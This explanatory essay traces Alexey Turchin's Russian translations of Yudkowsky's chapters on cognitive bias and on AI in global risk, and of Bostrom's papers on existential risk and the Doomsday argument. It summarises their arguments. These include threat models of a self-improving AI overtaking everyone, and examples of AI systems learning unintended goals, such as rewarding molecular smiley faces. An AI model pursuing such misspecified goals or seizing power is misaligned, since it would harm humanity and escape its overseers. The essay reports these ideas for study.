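# Alexey Turchin's Russian translations of Yudkowsky and Bostrom on global risk

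## Who is Alexey Turchin, and which texts did he translate?

Alexey Turchin (born 1973) is a Russian writer on human extinction and life extension. Around 2006–2008 he translated a handful of English texts about threats to human survival into Russian. Two were book chapters by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and at least three were papers by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, one written with the physicist Max Tegmark. The originals date from 1999 to 2006, when very few people treated human extinction as a subject of its own.

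Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, an undated biography written while he was still a student there. By then he had published a Russian novel, *Walk in the Forest*, about an attempt to create a world without suffering. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, he has worked at the Science for Life Extension foundation in Moscow since 2010 and founded a startup that collects data about people in the hope of one day returning them to life. AI has remained one of his main concerns. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), a press profile, he describes an open letter he is writing to a future hostile AI, with five kinds of argument for leaving humanity alone. He thought then that such an AI would most probably not appear within a century but could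 come in as little as ten years.

In the 2000s, Turchin was part of the Russian Transhumanist Movement. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The Russian group formed around 2003, and its organisers were Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kirilyuk. Like Turchin, Kirilyuk was a translator. He translated into Russian the work of David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering by redesigning biology. Turchin listed the movement as his affiliation when he posted on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog around the end of 2008.

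Turchin belongs to the large advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit with the motto "Safeguarding Humanity". The foundation hosts articles on dangers to civilisation, some of them in Russian. Its biography of him opens with an extract from his article "Is SETI dangerous?", which argues that searching for alien radio signals is itself risky. A distant civilisation could broadcast a computer program with instructions for running it, and a naive listener who ran it might release a hostile AI. The argument depends on the idea of a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program able to improve itself. Turchin was evidently using the ideas of the people he translated in his own work.

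### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a subject without a field

In 2006 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and held no university post. Bostrom had become the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) had made him a leading writer on observation selection effects, the distortions in evidence that arise because only surviving observers can collect it. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom was editing with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" (the bias chapter) is about systematic errors in human judgment, and "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (the AI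 chapter) is about the dangers and promise of machines more capable than people.

Oxford University Press published the volume in July 2008. Before that, little had been written about human extinction as a single problem. Bostrom still notes on his website, beside his 2002 paper, that "relatively little serious work has been done in this important area." The paper's reference list suggests why. Astronomers had written about asteroid impacts, and physicists about whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. Virologists had reported an engineered mousepox virus that overcame genetic resistance in mice, and engineers had worried about self-copying nanomachines. These specialists published for others in their own fields. Only a few items on the list deal with the end of humanity in general, among them the philosopher John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996), a magazine article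 on twenty ways the world could end, and an essay in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

Funding was also scarce. In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom guesses that a million dollars could greatly increase research on the subject, while the same sum spent on world peace would make almost no difference.

Two terms from this literature recur in everything Turchin translated or wrote. One is "global catastrophic risk", which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use for anything that could bring death and destruction to the world as a whole, as wars and plagues have done in the past. Baum (2011), in *Bibliography*, a reading list on the subject, uses it for events that would significantly harm or even end civilisation worldwide. These definitions differ mostly in emphasis, and both fit a working definition of the term as the risk of an event that would seriously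 harm humanity worldwide.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk more narrowly, as a threat that could either end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people across every inhabited continent. It was a global catastrophe by any definition, but not an existential one, because humanity recovered and its long-run prospects survived. A permanent halt to technological progress might kill nobody at the time and still count as existential, because it would prevent humanity from reaching most of its potential. Whether a disaster is existential therefore depends on whether humanity can ever recover from it, rather than on how many people die.

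### Which translations are his

The main evidence is the Lifeboat biography. The Lifeboat Foundation lists five translations by Turchin there, and adds that he is responsible for all the Russian translations on its site. It names no authors for the five, and two of the titles look as if someone had turned them back into English from Russian. "Artificial intelligence as a factor in global risk" must be Yudkowsky's AI chapter, with the "positive and negative" dropped. "Systematic errors that affect the risk assessment" is a looser match, but "systematic errors" is a natural way to put "cognitive biases" into Russian, and the rest of the title fits the bias chapter and no other text on Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's side of the subject that is likely to have been on Turchin's desk. The other three titles are almost letter for letter those of Bostrom's papers: "Existential Risks", "A Primer on the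 Doomsday Argument" and "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" (The doomsday argument is an argument from probability that humanity's early end is likelier than other evidence suggests, given our place in the order of all human births.)

This list is probably Turchin's own account of his work, since advisory board biographies usually come from their subjects. There is no obvious reason to doubt it. "Existential Risks" is the most securely attributed of the five texts because there is a second piece of evidence for it. A Russian website devoted to the mathematician Sergei Kurdyumov has the full text of Bostrom's paper in Russian, under the title *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания* ("Threats to the existence of humanity. An analysis of extinction scenarios"). A credit line below the footnotes reads "Перевод: Алексей Валерьевич Турчин" ("Translation: Alexey Valeryevich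 Turchin").

On his main site, Bostrom notes Russian versions of "Existential Risks", the "Primer", "How Unlikely" and a later paper, "Anthropic Shadow", which he wrote with Ćirković and Anders Sandberg. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, on a second site about reasoning from observation selection effects, he also marks "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking" as available in Russian. He names no translator for any of these, though he does for some other translations, such as an Arabic and an Azerbaijani version of other papers. But he leaves Turchin's name off "Existential Risks" too, even though the Russian copy credits him, so its absence elsewhere isn't evidence that someone else translated those papers.

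Neither "Anthropic Shadow" nor "Alive and Kicking" is among the five translations by Turchin that Lifeboat lists. I think he probably translated "Anthropic Shadow", but this is a guess based on its subject matter. His own writings on the Lifeboat list include *Observer Fate* and *Natural Disasters and Anthropic Principle*, and his blog post of late 2008 discusses how observation selection might hide the true rate of natural disasters, which is very close to the theme of "Anthropic Shadow".

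Other people certainly translated some of the later texts. The Russian version of "Why We Need Friendly AI" by Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), *Почему нам нужен дружественный ИИ*, carries Pavel Mokin's name. (Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI built to have and keep goals that are good for people.) Volunteers translated *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on AI risk by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, as the appeal *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating “Smarter Than Us”)* shows.

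| Text | Author | Date of the original | Evidence for the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Credited to Turchin* | | | |
| Bias chapter | Yudkowsky | Drafts 2006, in print 2008 | Title on the Lifeboat Foundation list |
| AI chapter | Yudkowsky | Drafts 2006, in print 2008 | Title on the Lifeboat Foundation list |
| "Existential Risks" | Bostrom | First version 2001, in print 2002 | Lifeboat Foundation list; credit line in the Russian copy of Bostrom |
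| "A Primer on the Doomsday Argument" | Bostrom | 1999 | Title on the Lifeboat Foundation list |
| "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" | Tegmark and Bostrom | 2005 | Title on the Lifeboat Foundation list |
| *Translator not named* | | | |
| "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking" | Bostrom | 1999 | None; Bostrom notes only that a Russian version exists |
| "Anthropic Shadow" | Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom | 2010 | None; Bostrom notes only that a Russian version exists |
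| *Translated by others* | | | |
| "Why We Need Friendly AI" | Muehlhauser and Bostrom | 2014 | Pavel Mokin, named in the Russian text of Muehlhauser and Bostrom |
| *Smarter Than Us* | Armstrong | 2014 | Volunteers, thanked in *Russian native speakers wanted as editors* |

### When he made them

The two Yudkowsky chapters are the easiest of the texts to date. On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, emailed drafts of both to several mailing lists, including the World Transhumanist Association's, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes while he could still correct them. Turchin is unlikely to have had either text before that day. As he was a transhumanist in Moscow, the lists are also an obvious way the drafts could have reached him.

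A revised draft followed within three months. The bias chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), is dated 31 August 2006. The AI chapter has a draft of the same date, which the Kurdyumov site hosts in English (Yudkowsky, 2006), so the August text was the one circulating among at least some Russian readers. If Turchin worked from the June or August draft, differences between his Russian and the English printed in 2008 may come from Yudkowsky's later editing rather than from the translation.

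The Lifeboat biography, and the five translations listed in it, should date from no later than 2008. It describes Turchin as "currently working on" a Russian book called *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, and the Future of Humanity Institute's publication list includes the finished work, an online book, under 2008. The list gives the same year for Bostrom's foreword, under the title *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe*. (The strange title is probably a dictionary's rendering of *vvodnoe slovo*, which can mean either an introductory word or, in grammar, a parenthetical one.)

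However, the same biography invites visitors to read the book a few lines before it says that Turchin is still writing it. He may have put a draft online before he finished, which would be normal for an online book. Or Lifeboat's staff may have added links over the years without correcting the older sentence, in which case the list of translations could also have grown after 2008. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely to me, because the newest of the five original texts dates from 2006, and a list updated into the 2010s would probably include a later one.

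This puts the Russian versions of the two Yudkowsky chapters between June 2006 and, with fair confidence, the end of 2008. Russian readers may well have had them before the English volume was published. The date range for the translation of "How Unlikely" is nearly the same, since Tegmark and Bostrom published the paper in *Nature* in 2005.

The remaining two translations are harder to date. Turchin could have translated the "Primer" at any time after 1999. A footnote in "Existential Risks" narrows the range a little. In both the Russian copy and the printed English, Bostrom remarks that he wrote one passage before the attacks of 11 September and that American defence priorities have shifted since. Turchin therefore used the revised text, not the first version of 2001. He may still have translated it several years before he translated Yudkowsky, and the credit line gives no year.

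## What do the two Yudkowsky chapters argue?

Yudkowsky wrote the chapters as a pair. In his June 2006 email circulating the first drafts, he recommended that anyone planning to read both start with the one on biases. His reason, given in the AI chapter, is that many biases get worse when information is sparse, and AI is the hardest to discuss of all the risks in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### Drafts, licence and other languages

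Yudkowsky's bias chapter seems to have changed little between the revised draft of August 2006 and the book of 2008. The experiments on availability, hindsight and the conjunction fallacy have the same figures in both, with only small corrections to the wording. For example, the claim that "people" fail to extrapolate from small hazards to large ones became a claim about "most people". A Russian translation from the draft would therefore have lost very little.

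Yudkowsky called the AI chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk" in June, but by August he had renamed it "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The Lifeboat Foundation's title for Turchin's translation includes the word "factor", which suggests that he worked from the August text or a later one. The Lifeboat title omits "positive and negative", the words that explain why Yudkowsky (2006) chose his title. He thought that matters would be simple if AI were purely a danger, but that it might also be the best protection against every other existential risk.

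On his website, Yudkowsky (2007) offers the AI chapter under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and distribute it if they credit him and leave the text unaltered. The bias chapter's page has the same terms. A translation counts as an altered version under this kind of licence, so Turchin would ordinarily have needed permission. Neither page mentions a Russian translation or permission for one, though Turchin could easily have asked by email.

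The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site also has Chinese and Korean versions of the AI chapter, both with the date of the August draft. The Chinese heading describes the Oxford volume as already published, so at least one translator apparently still used the 2006 text after the book came out.

### The bias chapter

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky argues that few people want to destroy the world. Even reckless scientists and greedy companies need it to exist to enjoy their gains. He concludes that if anything does destroy the Earth, "it will probably be by mistake". How people make mistakes is therefore a central question for anyone who studies extinction.

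Yudkowsky draws on the heuristics and biases programme in psychology. Heuristics are quick methods of thought that usually give good approximate answers but also produce biases. None of the experiments was about human extinction, so he is extrapolating when he applies their findings to it. He acknowledges that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed and says there should be one.

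Availability is the ease with which examples of something come to mind, and people use it to judge how common the thing is. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". In a 1978 study by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors correlated strongly with the newspapers' selective coverage (0.85 and 0.89).

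Nobody can recall a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of one. Research on floods partly supports him. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood in recent experience as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees stop small floods and create a false sense of security. The rare large flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

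The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 88 students a description of Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Eighty-nine percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

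Yudkowsky cites a second experiment to answer the objection that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. In it, 125 students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and would win $25 if their chosen sequence came up. Some 65% preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never come up without it. He writes that the fallacy has survived every test meant to disprove it. This is a little strong, since far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of a hundred such women fit each description. But forecasters rarely frame their questions that way. At an international congress on forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the chance of a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of such a break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The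 second group gave higher probabilities.

A vivid story about one disaster can therefore attract money that would do more good spent on defences against any disaster. Detailed reassurances mislead in the same way. If humanity is safe only as long as A, B, C, D and E all hold, each extra condition makes the reassurance sound better but less likely to be true. People also underrate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). This applies to extinction because any one of many causes would be enough.

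Scope neglect means that people's concern does not grow with the size of a problem. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the last 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel.

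The effect extends to human lives. When researchers raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. Yudkowsky infers that a threat to 100 million people will not move anyone ten times as much as a threat to 10 million. He suspects that something else also distorts how people think about extinction, because people who would never hurt a child can discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged with myths and films. He calls this observation anecdotal.

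The most striking numbers concern overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities such as total US egg production by giving a range they felt 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 did. After people in another experiment heard a long explanation of the problem and saw how badly they had done, their miss rate fell from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. Experts do badly as well. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Their ranges should each have had a 50% chance of including the true height, but none included it.

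This applies to expert assurances that some catastrophe is a million-to-one chance. Unless the expert has actuarial data or a precise and well-confirmed model, Yudkowsky suggests treating such a figure as more like 20 to 1, though he says this isn't an exact conversion. Calculations can also fail, as when the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced a 15-megaton explosion instead of the expected four to eight because the physicists had left out a reaction in lithium-7. Yudkowsky includes himself among the overconfident. He once put a 90% probability on somebody developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter he considered this "complete gibberish".

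Yudkowsky deliberately discusses overconfidence only after confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. He considers research on overconfidence dangerous to people who apply it selectively. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident can use this against every expert they dislike and never against themselves, and will then change their mind more slowly than before. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Balanced arguments made the students' views more extreme, and the politically knowledgeable students were more biased than the rest because they could think of more objections to arguments they disliked.

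His remedy is to settle the facts before discussing anyone's psychology. Estimating how often asteroids strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record, and calling a worried person "apocalyptic" doesn't change the frequency. The same rule applies to people who share his worries. He lists a dozen or so psychological reasons why people might ignore extinction risks, but such a list would be just as easy to write if the risks were tiny.

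### The AI chapter

The AI chapter describes a more specific form of catastrophe by mistake, in which somebody presses a button, confident that it does something quite different from what it does. Yudkowsky thinks the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. By his own account, there were no major works on the subject to cite when he wrote. He also tended to picture a future AI as code that programmers design and understand, whereas companies now train large neural networks whose workings they understand only in part. The chapter is best read as a view from 2006–2008.

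The AI chapter begins with the error of imagining AI as human. People predict each other by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. Yudkowsky attributes this likeness to genetics, since complex machinery can evolve only when nearly every member of a species shares it. If an adaptation needs ten genes and only half the population has each of them, just one individual in 1,024 will have the whole set. Nothing similar makes an AI resemble a person, but people forget this even when they know it. In a 1996 study, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told subjects stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, which had sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The subjects still pictured it as having strongly human characteristics.

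The range of possible minds is enormous, and all humans occupy a tiny corner of it. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. So there is no general answer to what AIs will want. People instead infer what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Pessimists make this mistake when they argue that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could, and optimists make it when they argue the same way about medical cures.

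Yudkowsky argues that people can pick out one particular design whose good effects they have solid reasons to expect. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean both the knowledge needed to do this and the machine itself. The objection he heard most often was that a sufficiently clever machine could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He answers that being able to do so wouldn't give it a motive to. Similarly, a person who doesn't want anyone to die would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder. This doesn't rule out accidental changes, for which he only sketches an answer. He suggests that an AI might check each modification by formal proof, as engineers do for chips with 155 million transistors.

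Attempts at Friendly AI can fail technically or philosophically. Philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. Yudkowsky's example is communism, which would have had some resonance in Moscow. The first communists were idealists who sincerely expected workers to have better lives, and programmers who built their favourite political system into an AI could be just as sincere. But they would have made the system the AI's goal, rather than the better lives it was meant to bring, so the AI could not drop the system on learning that it made people miserable.

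Technical failure means the code doesn't do what its makers think it does. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then treat human happiness as their own reward. Yudkowsky objected that a system trained on smiling faces might also accept tiny molecular pictures of smiles. It would behave properly while it could produce smiles only by helping people, but go wrong once it was powerful enough to cover the galaxy with the pictures. He illustrated this with a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about an army neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal with a newer one. The tank story is weak evidence,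 but researchers have since documented many systems that learned something other than what their makers intended.

Yudkowsky next considers how fast AI could improve. An AI that is good at designing AI could improve itself, which would make it better at further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but the reaction changed completely once k passed 1. Similarly, if each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 more on average, a single one leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out, whereas at an average of 1.0006 the expected number grows without limit.

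The analogy shows how a gradual build-up could end in a sudden jump, but not whether AI research has such a threshold or where it would be. Yudkowsky drew evidence closer to the subject from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet our ancestors went from caves to skyscrapers in very little evolutionary time. He considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely, but declined to give narrow confidence intervals.

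How fast AI gains power also determines which kind of strategy can work. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money, while a majoritarian strategy needs most voters, countries or AI researchers, for example, to cooperate. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, and the friendly ones could restrain the rest, ordinary laws and shared good practice might be enough. But if the first AI to pass some threshold can overtake everyone else, the outcome depends on that AI, and its makers have to make it friendly on the first attempt. Yudkowsky mostly planned for the second case. He thought that preparing for a sudden jump that never comes would do little harm, while a plan that relies on slow growth could fail catastrophically.

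### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked in AI, was among those who commented on the AI chapter before publication. He and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is their word for a very sudden takeoff).

Hanson agrees that machines will probably become better than people at almost all mental tasks, but disputes that it will happen suddenly and in one place. In a 2014 post, which the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes, he finds it hard to accept that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take a single machine from feeble to overwhelming within weeks. He sees intelligence as just an average of ability over many tasks, so one discovery is unlikely to raise all of it at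 once. He also argues from economic history that farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, but the innovations came from many people and spread, so no single inventor came to rule the world.

Yudkowsky replies that the human brain stayed the same throughout that history, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes what makes the discoveries, so past growth is a poor guide. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. This is a better formulation than the reactor analogy because people could try to estimate those returns. But high returns alone wouldn't prove Yudkowsky right about a local takeoff. One project would also have to keep most of its gains to itself, and Hanson expects useful improvements to come from many places and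 to spread.

Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for governments to halt the development of superhuman AI by international agreement. In the AI chapter he had written that halting a technology tends to require unanimous cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. AI systems have also begun to do some AI research work, such as writing code for experiments, so people can start to measure the feedback that he and Hanson had to argue about by analogy. Several laboratories speeding up together would fit Hanson's expectations better, while a sudden and lasting lead for one of them would fit Yudkowsky's.

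## What do the Bostrom papers argue, and how did Turchin put them into Russian?

Yudkowsky's chapters explain how people misjudge the risk of extinction and examine one such risk in detail. The three Bostrom papers whose translations are credited to Turchin deal with the more basic questions of which disasters count as existential and how to estimate the chance of an event that would leave nobody to record it.

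### "Existential Risks"

Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Three levels of scope and two of intensity give a grid with six cells. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster or find ways to live with it. A "terminal" one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, so a life sentence in prison counts as terminal for the prisoner.

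| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Car theft | Fatal car crash |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom classes even a world war with conventional weapons as endurable.

Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. He therefore counts the first atomic explosion as the first existential risk that humans created, since there was some concern beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that this could not have happened.

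People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by living through many of them and adjusting. This can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Bostrom grants that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones, but most of the serious risks have no milder version to study. He concludes that people have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before any disaster happens. They are likely to pay too little, since safety from extinction is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed.

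Acting to prevent a future disaster means relying on guesses about what might cause it. Bostrom's most contentious example of such action involves a country that refuses to regulate machines able to build self-copying "nanobots", which could eat the biosphere. If persuasion and pressure failed, he thinks other states would be justified in attacking it first. In 2002 he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the likeliest cause of sudden extinction, ahead of nuclear war, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth and engineered germs fifth. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Researchers in the field now mostly worry far more about AI and engineered germs than about nanobots, so a pre-emptive war based on his ranking could have targeted the wrong technology.

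Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the definitions refer to "posthumanity", a future society of people whose abilities and lifespans have been greatly extended by technology.

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life from Earth, such as a terrorist's release of nanobots.
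- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to reach posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, so that the survivors could never rebuild it.
- **Shrieks** lead to posthumanity, but only to a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, somebody's mind might run on a computer, improve itself faster than anyone could follow, and remake the world to suit itself.
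- **Whimpers** are slow. A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolution among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spend resources on play, or anything else that brings no competitive advantage, would lose out to those that don't, and the winners might not even be conscious. He suggests the only way to avoid this may be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

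Of Bostrom's classes of risk, only bangs require anyone to die. He defines the others by comparison with a posthuman future that many readers may not want. A stable society that never developed the technology to enhance people would count as a crunch, however happy its members were. Bostrom admits that identifying a shriek requires a judgment about what is desirable, but so does identifying a crunch. This difficulty would have troubled Turchin's fellow transhumanists less than most readers.

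Bostrom personally estimates the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, perhaps considerably more, but gives no calculation. He warns that films and novels may distort such estimates, because sudden extinction with no heroes makes a poor story and so seems far-fetched. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument about availability bias.

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and great wealth afterwards, while another gives a 91% chance and a modest living. Under maxipok, the second policy is better. Under the better-known maximin rule, people choose the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects maximin for existential risks because some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is the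 same whatever people do. Maximin would then imply that everyone should start "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

The case for maxipok depends on how much weight future generations deserve. Someone who cares much less about people born in a thousand years has less reason to give up wealth now for that extra 1%. Bostrom says the rule is not absolute, because there are other moral aims.

Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that vaccines, for instance, come before biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence early because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers. Yudkowsky's emphasis on getting it right at the first attempt implies that extra time would make the first superintelligence safer, which would weaken Bostrom's argument.

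### The Doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and John Leslie developed it. Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) introduces it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7.

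You would draw that ball with probability 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000,000 from the large one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each of these by the probability you started with, here 1/2:

P(ten balls | number 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

Nobody disputes that the left urn almost certainly has ten balls, but people aren't drawn from urns. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, in the version Turchin translated, therefore replaces the urns with a hundred numbered cubicles. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person in each cubicle, and if it lands tails, he fills only the first ten. You find yourself in number 7. The chance of that is 1/10 if the coin landed tails and 1/100 if it landed heads, so by the same calculation the probability of tails is about 91%.

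This step relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should think of yourself as someone picked at random from among all observers. He supports it with an example in which people in ninety blue cubicles and ten red ones, one person in each, bet on the color of their own. If everyone bets on blue, 90% of them win, compared with only about half if they decide by tossing coins.

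The Primer then considers two possible futures for humanity. In "Doom Early", people die out within a century, after 200 billion have lived. In "Doom Late", they colonise the galaxy and number 200 trillion. About 60 billion people were born before you. That place in the order of births is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. Someone who began with a 5% probability of Doom Early, or odds of 1 to 19, should now accept odds of 1,000 to 19, or about 98%.

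Bostrom argues that your birth rank is evidence to the extent that it is likelier under one hypothesis than under the other. This is his reply to the common objection that any birth rank is unlikely, so yours can't prove anything. Efforts to prevent extinction can still help under this argument. If they cut the initial probability of Doom Early from 5% to 0.1%, the final probability would fall from 98% to about 50%.

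Other objections are harder to answer. One of Bostrom's thought experiments from 1996 has three buildings with a hundred sleepers each, one to a floor, and a fourth with three sleepers on its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone inside. You wake and find that you are on the second floor. Doomsday reasoning starts from a 75% chance that the building is full and cuts it to 8%, because so few people in a full building are that low down. But 300 of the 303 sleepers are in full buildings, so waking up should have first raised your estimate to 99%. Learning that you are on the second floor then lowers it to 75%.

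If existing works like waking up, the Doomsday argument cancels out in the same way. But the sleepers exist whether or not anyone wakes them, while people who are never born don't exist at all. The self-indication assumption would justify treating the two cases alike. It holds that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Bostrom later rejected this assumption and argued against it in a 2003 paper with Ćirković.

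Bostrom thinks the flaw in the Doomsday argument may lie in its "reference class", the set of observers from which you should regard yourself as a random sample. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his *Anthropic Bias*, derives the argument by assuming that the class includes every observer. If posthumans belong to a different class, an early place in the order of human births may mean only that posthumans will soon replace people like us. There is no agreed theory of which class to use.

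Bostrom calls the argument "inconclusive", though "not for any trivial reason". In "Existential Risks" he goes further and says that applying it to humanity's actual situation would be a mistake, so he can hardly have relied on it for his 25%. The argument is still disputed, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Reasoning about doom* that the many problems in its usual formulations get in the way when he teaches the subject.

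### A limit on natural catastrophes

Observation selection effects also undermine the argument that, because life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, natural events able to destroy the planet must be very rare. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. In 2002 Bostrom left open how much this should worry anyone, because he had no theory that would settle it.

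Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a way round the problem for some disasters. They started from the fear that experiments at the Brookhaven particle collider might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The simplest way is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune have survived for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see many stars more than ten billion years old.

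This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it approaching, and any part of the universe we can observe must have escaped it so far. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. If such catastrophes strike a region of space once every τ years on average, the region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should live on planets that formed early.

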